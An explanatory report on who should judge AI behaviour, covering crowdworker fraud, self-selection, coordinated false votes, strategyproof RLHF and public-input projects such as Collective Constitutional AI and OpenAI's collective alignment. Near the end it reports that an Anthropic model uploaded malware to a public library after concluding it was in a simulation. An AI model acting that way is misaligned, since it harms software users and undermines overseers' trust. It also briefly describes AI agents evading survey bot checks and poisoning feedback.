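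Scale AI has faced more serious claims about a project that was meant to use specialists. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 report by *Inc.* magazine, which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that trained Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them, and recalled receiving 800 spammers in a single batch.

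A Scale AI spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had removed spam before sending anything to customers. Landymore does not say how much spam reached Google, so the report is better evidence about Scale AI's recruitment than about Google's models. Scale AI also supplied the science and coding judges for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. The allegations are not about that dataset, but they show why a developer should check judges' degrees itself or ask for proof that its supplier did.

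An open survey link can cause the same problem without a supplier. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised in September 2025 through foot-care clinics, professional bodies and social media. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses. If 60 were genuine, real participants made up less than 3% of the data.

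### Self-selected participants

A sample can be skewed even when every participant is real and honest. Suppose 30% of patients want a blunt medicine warning, and they are three times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. They will make up 56% of the answers. Collecting ten times as many answers the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

Users' ratings are the most exposed to self-selection, because people choose when to click a thumbs-up or vote on a site such as Chatbot Arena. Self-selection also affects samples meant to be representative when the people invited can decline, and specialists who volunteer to review AI may be unusually keen on it or worried about it. Adjusting the results by age and sex helps only if participants hold similar views to non-participants of the same age and sex.

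Velutharambath and colleagues' survey probably has this problem too. Only 162 of the 401 people who opened it finished it, and researchers who had caught crowdworkers using AI may have been more willing to spend the 14 minutes it took. That would make the survey's 44% figure too high, while AI use that researchers never noticed would make it too low.

### Organised votes and captured panels

People can also coordinate to skew the results. Researchers have shown that small amounts of deliberately false feedback can distort what a model learns, and that organised votes can shift public rankings of models.

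Suppose 1,000 members of the public vote between a gentle and a blunt version of a warning, and the gentle version wins by 550 to 450. Adding 101 false votes for the blunt version, about 9% of the new total, reverses the result to 551 to 550. With 10,000 voters and the same split, it would take 1,001 false votes, still about 9%. If a panel of seven specialists splits 4 to 3, changing one member's mind can reverse the result.

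One member is a seventh of the panel, so the panel is slightly harder to corrupt when measured by the share of votes needed. In practice, the risk depends on how easily someone can obtain those votes. Creating 101 accounts on an open website may be trivial, but getting 101 fake participants into a sample that officials draw from a population register may be very difficult. Changing a specialist's vote means approaching a real person, who may refuse and report the attempt.

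A panel is easier to influence through legitimate means. A developer that appoints the members can choose people who already agree with it, and members who depend on it for fees or research access may hesitate to vote against it. If a fifth of the pharmacists qualified for a panel have financial ties to drug companies, a random panel of seven has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 3% chance that they form a majority. Even one member with ties decides the verdict when the other six split evenly.

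The argument over AI survey-takers shows how hard it can be to find knowledgeable people with no stake. The lead researcher on the Prolific-funded study works for Prolific, and signed the reply to Westwood with a former adviser to the company. Litman, who thinks fears of AI agents are exaggerated for now, helped found a competitor of Prolific. They may well be right, and they have seen data that outsiders have not. Westwood declined to join the Prolific study and pointed to the company's financial interest in the outcome, Retraction Watch reports.

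A developer can publish members' interests, draw each panel at random from a longer list and let an outside body keep the list. It can also require five votes out of seven to approve a dose. If only three members honestly think an unsafe dose is acceptable, someone would then have to win over two more, instead of the one needed for a simple majority. Three members could also block a safe dose, though this will usually do less harm than approving an unsafe one.

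### Identity checks and test questions

Identity checks are the main defence against false votes. According to Rothschild and colleagues, platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each participant, track behaviour across surveys, verify devices and look for unusual patterns in the whole pool. These checks should catch someone who runs a hundred accounts, but they are less likely to catch a verified person who copies answers from a chatbot.

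Researchers traditionally guard against careless answers by mixing in questions with known answers. With ten two-option questions and a pass mark of eight, someone clicking at random passes about 5% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. But chatbots pass too, and in the Prolific-funded study they beat people on nearly every measure of data quality. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data. A hard knowledge test might even fill the participant pool with people who use AI.

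Zhang and colleagues' best tests therefore measured how respondents completed the survey, for example whether their typing had a human rhythm. Six agents failed every time, but their designers did not know what the tests were. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests, passed the four it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, but the survey paid only $1, so the tests would deter anyone using such an agent to make money, though they might not deter a group that cares about the result.

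Developers should keep their tests secret and change them often. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found at least seven confidential Google instruction manuals in Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open.

### Limiting each person's influence

Suppose ten enthusiasts in a pool of 1,000 users each submit 50 ratings, and everyone else submits one. The ten supply about a third of the ratings. If the developer gives each person the same total weight, their share falls to 1%. Equal weighting works only if identity checks ensure that each account belongs to a different person.

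A developer can also combine answers using a method that is harder to distort. Say five patients rate how blunt they want a warning to be from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The average is 5.4 and the median, or middle answer, is 5. If the patient who wants a 3 exaggerates and says 0, the average falls to 4.8 but the median stays at 5. That patient could move the median only by answering above 5, which would make the warning blunter. A method is strategyproof if no judge can ever get a result they prefer by lying.

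Strategyproof methods can be very costly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied judges who want different things from a model and may lie to get them. They proved that with *k* judges, and without further assumptions, any strategyproof form of RLHF has a worst case in which

$$\frac{\text{average benefit to the judges}}{\text{best possible average benefit}} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

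With 100 judges, a strategyproof rule, under which no judge can gain by lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1% of what an ideal method would achieve if everyone were honest. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an older result in voting theory. When there are three or more options, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose the rule follows the first of 100 patients, who values a technical warning at 1 and a gentle one at 0.99. The other 99 value the gentle warning at 0.99 and the technical one at 0. The rule picks the technical warning, for an average benefit of 0.01 instead of 0.99. A rule that always chose between a blunt warning and the technical one would also fail these patients, because it could never pick the gentle one.

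This loss is a worst case and would be small if judges mostly wanted the same thing. For a single choice between two warnings, an ordinary majority vote is already strategyproof, so there is no such loss.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise for harder cases. They estimate how much each judge values each feature of an answer, such as its length or bluntness, and take the median value for each feature. They choose the behaviour that scores best under a cautious estimate of those medians. Judges can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each judge supplies more comparisons, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of judges and comparisons grow.

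The guarantee assumes that a developer can adjust every feature independently, but a more complete warning, for example, is usually longer. The method may also need a lot of data. One term in the researchers' limit on the error grows with the number of judges, so keeping that term constant with twice as many judges takes four times as many comparisons from each judge. The guarantee also covers only one person lying alone, and a large enough group can still move the median.

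### Paying for truthful answers

Of the 88 studies in Kaur and colleagues' review that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a flat payment, which rewards people for finishing quickly. A developer who knows some of the answers can instead use those questions as hidden tests and pay a bonus for accuracy on them. This gives people a reason to read and answer honestly, but also a reason to ask a chatbot.

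Questions of value have no right answer to reward, so some schemes pay people for agreeing with one another. Suppose a patient wants a blunt warning but thinks 60% of the others want a gentle one. With a $1 bonus for matching a randomly chosen person, the patient expects 40 cents for an honest answer and 60 cents for a false one, so the developer would be paying people to hide their views when they think most others disagree.

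Other schemes charge people according to how much their answers change the outcome for everyone else, so that no one gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical, and crowdworkers would probably not agree to pay to give their opinions. A bonus is also unlikely to influence a group whose members care more about the outcome than the money.

### Who does screening remove?

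Every screening test removes some honest people. Suppose 50 people in a pool of 1,000 are cheating. A test that catches all 50 but also fails 2% of the honest people would remove 19 honest people. Zhang and colleagues rejected several tests that failed more than 16% of the people they had watched in person. At a 16% failure rate, a test would remove 152 honest people from this pool, about three for every cheat.

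If honest people fail checks at random, the developer only loses money, but it has a worse problem if those who fail have different views from those who pass. A check on typing might remove patients with arthritis, who may have strong opinions about medicine packaging. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI-written answers, 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style to identify them, and 17 had rejected submissions. Some of the rejected workers may only have written formal English. According to *Inc.*, Scale AI went further, calling in memos for the exclusion of contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A developer that did this would lose honest workers along with the spammers, including some who could say how a warning reads to a Kenyan patient.

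Test questions can remove dissenters directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its test questions from examples on which earlier judges had agreed very strongly. This is a sensible way to check whether people understand a task, but it assumes that the earlier judges were right. If a developer drew its test questions from lay judges' answers about herbal remedies, it would reject a pharmacist who correctly disagreed with them.

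The same danger applies to methods that give less weight to people who disagree. Ghiasvand and colleagues say their method is for recovering a reference answer, and they contrast it with research that treats disagreement as information worth keeping. One approach they cite trains a model to predict each judge's labels separately, so a minority's answers stay in the data.

A safer test asks for a fact that anyone who read the page would know, such as which two drugs the patient mentioned, rather than an opinion. The developer can also compare its results with and without the people it removed. If the results differ, the developer should interview some of the people it removed, as Litman's team did by video. Those who turn out to be real patients who dislike the developer's warning should go back into the pool.

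## What can the public contribute that specialists cannot?

Patients who dislike a developer's warning are worth keeping in the pool only if their opinions add something a pharmacist's do not. There are three reasons to think they do, and each would justify choosing different participants and giving them a different amount of power.

### Information, harms and consent

People know best what they want. A pharmacist can estimate how many overdoses a blunt warning would prevent, but can only guess how many patients would resent it. The developer can find out by asking a representative sample, without having to give its members any power over the decision. Asking would be unnecessary if a model could predict the sample's answers perfectly.

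People affected by a system may also notice harms that its designers miss. A blind patient may be the first to discover that screen-reading software skips a warning. To find such harms, it matters more that participants are varied than that they are representative. Google DeepMind's STELA project held small discussion groups with people from underrepresented communities, who produced a distinct set of fairness principles. The project had only 44 participants, according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), and it does not show that a specialist in disability or discrimination would have missed the same points.

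The third argument is that decisions affecting everyone need public consent, even if specialists would decide well. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, complains that developers are building the future without the people they are building it for. Better predictions of public opinion would not resolve this complaint, because it is about who decides. This argument supports giving the public the role Coyne calls authority. But the public can also consent to leaving a decision with specialists, as patients do when they rely on a drug regulator. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

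### Lippmann and Dewey

In the 1920s, Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had worked on propaganda during the First World War, thought modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to govern. He admitted that even he could not "find time to do what is expected of me" as a citizen. He wanted specialists to run public affairs and the public to back or oppose the people in charge.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted that finding the facts was a job for specialists, but he thought that specialists who never heard from the public would serve the interests of a few. He wanted citizens to judge how the specialists' findings affected their common concerns, which they could do without investigating the facts themselves. He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

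Both men would let the pharmacist set the dose, but they would disagree about how much patients should shape the warning. Lippmann's worry has since become more serious. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models runs to 84 pages, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and few patients will read it. But a developer or government could pay a small random group to study it for several weeks, and Lippmann's argument about busy citizens does not rule this out.

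Lippmann also doubted that there was a single public with a coherent opinion. Dewey replied that people form publics around problems they share, and that the purpose of democracy is to bring their conflicts into the open. Patients who take blood thinners might be one such public, and artists who object to AI-generated pictures might be another. Anyone who consults "the public" about AI therefore has to choose which public to ask.

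### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe the resulting model was the first that developers trained on principles from the public. The project used Constitutional AI, so an AI system compared the model's responses using those principles.

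A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race because it did not track it. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that spring, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public.

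Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them taken from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, such as reporting crimes, and kept 275 statements.

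They did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups by their votes, one about twice as large as the other, and the researchers scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula multiplies the two groups' estimated chances of agreeing with a statement. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one backed a statement, about 79% of all participants would agree with it, but its score would be only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.48. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to include 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85% support. The researchers then merged and reworded the statements.

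About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and school mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful, but slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution in the harmlessness test, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons.

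The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. This fits the argument that affected people notice harms. But the researchers did not analyse the statements by who wrote them, so the accessibility principles may not have come from people with disabilities. They also trained only one model on each constitution and did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

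When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People who want an impartial AI system may therefore get one whose answers are less like their own.

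### What OpenAI asked and what it declined

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out rules for how its models should behave. For the exercise described in its *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant ranked four AI-written responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and based them on 12 of its own principles (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). Participants could therefore show that they disliked how OpenAI applied a rule, but they had little chance to object to a rule that none of the prompts covered.

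OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how closely the written rules match participants' preferences, because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preferences and may have used them to fill gaps in the text.

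A researcher and an AI system separately turned the gaps into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. Summaries in OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe three of the decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any political topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
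| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had a good reason to decline tailored political content. Someone ranking responses to one user's request for help with a message does not see what happens when a campaign sends a million such messages. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again. It acknowledges that they judged each case without weighing such trade-offs and that it did not check its final proposals with them.

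The erotica decision shows how hard it is to tell whether public input changed anything, because participants supported something OpenAI already intended to allow eventually. In October 2025, less than two months after the deferral, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He might have made the same announcement without the survey.

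In January 2026 OpenAI released more of the data as CoVal. For each prompt, participants had rated possible features of an answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, which anyone can read to see why people preferred one response to another. OpenAI also made a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the full version includes relevant Islamic context as a criterion, but the short version omits it. OpenAI presents CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement and measuring how models behave, so it gives participants no new power over the rules.

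### Agreement on principles, disagreement on cases

Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed with one another, and they suggest that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. They scored the division over each statement from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, which is the score a statement would get if 85% of participants agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% were unsure.

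A less hopeful explanation is that people agree because the statements are vague. Nearly everyone would say that a medicine warning should be clear and respectful, including people who would disagree about every actual warning. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it. They also left conflicts between principles to the trained model, so the public was not asked about harder decisions, such as what an AI system should do when being honest would be unkind.

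A Google DeepMind experiment supports this explanation. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents negotiated on behalf of simulated people. When the agents wrote general policy statements, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. They found it harder to agree when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but OpenAI's real participants also disagreed with its rules most when they saw specific political and sexual content.

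*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further and calls the consensus behind a single aligned model an "illusion". It recommends asking people about specific values together with their trade-offs. A developer could do this for the medicine warning by showing patients two versions, with estimates of how many overdoses each would prevent and how many people would stop reading it.

### Countries, groups and individuals

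That criticism comes from an analysis of PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their replies. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so researchers can study how views vary with background. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found open disagreement about how human an AI system should seem and how strict its safety limits should be.

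PRISM participants held their own conversations, so a difference between two countries' ratings may partly reflect what people chose to talk about. DICES, a dataset from Google and other researchers, avoids this problem by having dozens of people rate the safety of the same chatbot conversations. The larger part of the dataset includes raters from the United States and India. Researchers can therefore compare the gap between groups with the spread of opinion within each.

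A gap between groups can change a decision and still be small beside the differences between individuals. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another want a gentle warning, the two majorities want opposite things. With equal numbers from each country, the share of the variation that nationality accounts for is

$$\frac{(0.55 - 0.50)^2}{0.50 \times 0.50} = 1\%$$

The other 99% of the variation is between people in the same country. Even if the split were 70% to 30%, nationality would account for only 16% of the variation. A developer that asks only Americans could choose the wrong default for Indian patients, but it would learn little about what a patient wants from knowing that the patient is Indian.

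Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal's criteria on 140 prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers one person preferred a little over 60% of the time, but matched the order of the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Some of the difference comes from people being careless or inconsistent, which averaging removes. The rest suggests that many people want something different from the crowd. No single default can satisfy all of them, however the sample is chosen, though a developer could let each patient choose how blunt the warnings should be.

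### Does anyone owe the public a say?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he argues that:

- the demand lacks a firm basis, because AI does not raise the question of legitimacy that public participation is meant to answer
- it duplicates existing forms of government
- participation takes resources, which leads to injustices of its own
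- participants can overlook moral problems and create new ones
- broad participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand.

He would prefer to make the public bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

The point about legitimacy is persuasive for many products. A government must justify its laws because people cannot opt out of them, but a patient who dislikes one chatbot's warnings can use another. The point is less persuasive when a hospital or government office chooses the chatbot, or when a few companies supply nearly everyone. Existing law also lets developers decide many things, including most of how their AI systems talk about politics or death. Paying panel members would reduce the burden on them, but the panel would still take time and money that regulators could use.

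In a paper on moral disagreement and the limits of value alignment, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give people good reason to accept an AI system's answers on controversial moral questions. Suppose a developer surveys the public about assisted dying, and 60% want its system to describe assisted dying as a reasonable choice. A patient in the other 40% has no reason to think the majority is morally right, and never agreed to be bound by the survey.

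An AI system could avoid some of these disputes by explaining both sides. It could also let users choose between moral perspectives within safe limits, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls steerable pluralism. These approaches are sensible for a conversation about assisted dying, although some people will think even-handedness is itself wrong. But they don't help with a decision that has to be the same for everyone, such as whether the system should help design a virus.

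André Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) ask whether democratic input could provide a better justification for an AI system's values than moral experts could. One possible justification is that democratic input leads to better values, and another is that it prevents illegitimate power. Because nobody can prove which moral theory is right, experts cannot fully justify imposing theirs, and a democratic decision might provide a political justification instead. But Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democratic input alone can prevent illegitimate coercion, and they want safeguards against AI monopolies. Competition matters because, if only one company's system were available, a patient who lost a vote on assisted dying would have no other system to use.

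### Poorly informed opinions

One objection to consulting the public is that many people have never thought about the questions developers might ask them. When Huang and colleagues ran a pilot without example statements, participants were often confused and made suggestions outside the scope of the exercise. Screening for familiarity with AI improved their data but made their sample less representative. The objection is serious when an opinion depends on a mistaken fact. For example, a patient may reject a blunt warning because they think overdoses of the medicine are harmless.

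The usual reply is deliberation, which gives people balanced information and time to discuss it before they decide. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI before making any decisions. This would largely answer Lippmann's complaint that citizens lack time, but it leaves open who decides what counts as balanced. Experts in government and industry would compile the training material, so AI companies could influence how the council saw them, though the council could also call its own witnesses, including critics of the industry.

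Discussion also gives some people more influence than others. Higher-status members of a group often talk more, and a confident retired doctor might dominate a panel on medicines. Anthis and colleagues tried to prevent this in simulated discussions by having each AI agent send one message per round under an alias. Even so, across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later and those that used Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

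In one study, 746 people each divided a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining a discussion, by sending an agent, and by answering questions from a single AI system that then wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But the other four members of the "direct" discussion were always AI agents, so nobody in the study deliberated with another person. Higher fairness ratings also don't show that participants were better informed or that the budgets were better.

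### Harm to minorities

Giving the public power means giving majorities power. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that *Collective Constitutional AI* is a kind of majority rule over people who disagree. The objection is partly unfair, because the group-aware score blocks a statement that either opinion group strongly opposes. But the score protects only groups that the software finds. Suppose 3% of participants use wheelchairs and are spread evenly between the two opinion groups. If all of them oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement has 97% support in each group. It scores 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94 and passes easily.

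Small deliberating bodies can also leave out minorities entirely. A randomly selected council of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some members of the group, but they will cast only about 1% of the votes. Reserving seats for such groups would ensure that somebody can describe a harm to the others, though those seats would still not be enough to win a vote.

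A firmer protection is to exempt some rights from any vote. A developer could rule that its system must not reveal a patient's medical history or give worse advice because of the patient's race, whatever the public prefers. Anthropic's original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for some of its principles. Such limits restrict the public's power, so they need a justification other than popularity. Somebody also has to interpret them. For example, free speech and protection from abuse conflict when a user asks for a cruel joke about a disabled person.

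Specialists do not automatically protect minorities better than the public does. A panel of pharmacists may have no blind members, and so may never learn that screen-reading software skips their warning. Limits that protect rights are as useful for restraining the panel as for restraining the public.

### Consultation without power

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* criticises earlier participatory projects for taking people's input but giving them no power over the final model. This is true of OpenAI's exercise, where the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided what to change. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the participants' principles went into a model, but only a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from that project, on disability rights.

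Little seems to have changed since. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. Other teams that OpenAI funded to test such methods ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part and difficulty combining views on divisive issues. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback.

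Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including law lecturers, a judge and a Vatican official, on the constitution it published in January 2026. These reviewers were closer to a specialist panel than to the public. According to the Harvard Gazette, one of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that the document does not flow "from the governed".

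The public's advice can be useful even when the public has no power over the decision. If the aim is to learn what patients want or to find a fault in the warning, the developer only needs to listen. The problem comes when a company treats advice as consent. *Positive Alignment* describes public-input exercises as a way to validate a constitution as the judgement of the wider community. Huang and colleagues were more careful and did not claim that their participants spoke for the American public.

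A company could make consultation more credible by publishing every proposal it rejects, with its reasons, or by agreeing in advance to accept the result on certain questions. Frazier's council would have more power, because it would choose three constitutions every two years and a company could sell models to the federal government only if it had trained them on one of the three. Companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidate constitutions, though organised groups would find it easiest to collect that many. Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, so the council could influence them but not force them to comply.

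The council would represent only Americans, though people in Kenya or India would use many of the same models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would have a better claim to speak for everyone affected, but it could not withhold government contracts, so it would depend on governments or companies choosing to follow its decisions.

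Even a company that accepted the public's rules could not promise that its models would follow them. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow its constitution. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had uploaded malware to a public software library after wrongly concluding that it was working in a simulation, arguably breaking one of the constitution's firmest rules.

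## How can specialists and the public share the work?

Even if patients choose how a medicine warning should sound, someone still has to check that each warning an AI system writes gives the right dose. A developer can combine the work of specialists and the public in several ways, and can use more than one at once.

### Specialists for facts, patients for values

The simplest arrangement is to divide the work by question, as Coyne recommends. In the medicine example, this works best if specialists describe the consequences of each warning and patients choose between them. Say pharmacists estimate that, for every 10,000 readers, a blunt warning would prevent four more overdoses than a gentle one but lead 30 more people to stop taking a medicine they need. The developer then asks a representative sample of patients how many people stopping treatment would be as bad as one overdose. If the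 typical answer is ten, four overdoses are as bad as 40 people stopping treatment, so the blunt warning is better. If the answer is five, they are only as bad as 20, so the gentle warning is better. The developer can reuse the patients' answer for many other warnings instead of consulting them about every sentence.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. The work Coyne cites supports splitting a question into parts, but not necessarily giving some parts to specialists and others to the public.

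This division of work starts to break down when the pharmacists decide which consequences to estimate. They counted overdoses and people who stopped treatment, but some patients may care just as much about being frightened. Letting patients add to the list first would help. Uncertainty is harder to deal with. If the pharmacists can say only that between 10 and 50 more people would stop treatment, patients who answered "ten" would want the blunt warning at one end of the range and the gentle one at the other. Someone then has to decide how cautious to be, which is partly a value judgment.

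A rule about values can also depend on facts that the AI system gets wrong. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that developers cannot cleanly separate facts from values when they build a model. For instance, a rule that mentions gender only works if the system recognises gender correctly. They cite a test in which commercial gender classifiers misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. Similarly, patients might vote for firmer warnings to frail people, but the system might fail to recognise who is frail.

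### Finding and training better lay judges

Dividing the work still leaves more factual checks than pharmacists could do. Irving and Askell's "superjudges" could take on some of these checks if the developer tested many lay candidates and trained the best.

Irving and Askell suggest comparing candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or specialists. They warn that any such filter could bias the pool. Comparing candidates with other lay judges would be riskiest, because it would reward people who share the crowd's belief about herbal remedies.

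The main evidence that such people exist is the superforecasters' record. They were the most successful 2% of thousands of online volunteers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If they had only been lucky, most would have done much worse the following year, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they were highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. The Good Judgment Project had also put them into elite teams, so their teammates may have contributed to their lasting success.

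Training helps too, though not by much. In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the researchers randomly assigned some of the project's forecasters to a course that took less than an hour. It taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Across four yearly tournaments, the course reduced the squared error of their forecasts by 6% to 11%. Someone who always gave a 61% chance to whatever then happened would improve by that much if they gave it 62–63% instead.

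That is a good result for an hour's training, but crowdworkers might gain less. The forecasters were volunteers, and about two thirds of those in the last two tournaments had some graduate education. Chang and colleagues also analysed only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Giving everyone the same course may also leave them with the same blind spots.

Some evidence also suggests that practice improves judging. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues were right 75.1% of the time in the first round of experiments and 82.7% in the third, after more practice. The study did not randomly assign who got more practice, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker workers leaving.

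It is much less clear whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another. Superforecasters did well on many topics, but all of those topics concerned world affairs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a related test, in which people read a debate and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a benefit that transfers, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 1.0). Even a significant increase would have shown only that knowledge carries over, not that skill does.

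### Giving better judges more weight

Once a developer knows how accurate its judges are, it can give the better ones more weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes the best rule for independent judges, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. A judge who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the answer with the greater total weight wins. A specialist who is right 85% of the time gets 1.73 and a lay judge who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the specialist counts for about four lay judges.

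The rule comes from multiplying odds. If both answers start out equally likely, the specialist's verdict makes the chosen answer 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 times as likely as the other. Each lay judge who disagrees divides those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Four lay judges divide them by 5.06, which is not quite enough to reverse the verdict, but five divide them by 7.59, which is enough. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that each weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

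Weighting stops lay judges from outvoting specialists, but it does not make them much more useful. Adding four lay judges to one specialist changes nothing, because they can never overturn the specialist's verdict. A fifth raises accuracy from 85% to only 85.3%, since the five can overturn the verdict only when they all agree. One specialist and 25 lay judges reach 91% accuracy and cost $24, at the earlier prices of $4 per specialist judgement and $0.80 per lay judgement. Three specialists would cost $12 and be right 94% of the time.

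The developer also has to estimate each judge's accuracy. A judge who answers 17 of 20 test questions correctly appears to be 85% accurate and gets a weight of 1.73. One more correct answer would raise the weight to 2.20, one fewer would lower it to 1.39, and a perfect score would make it infinite.

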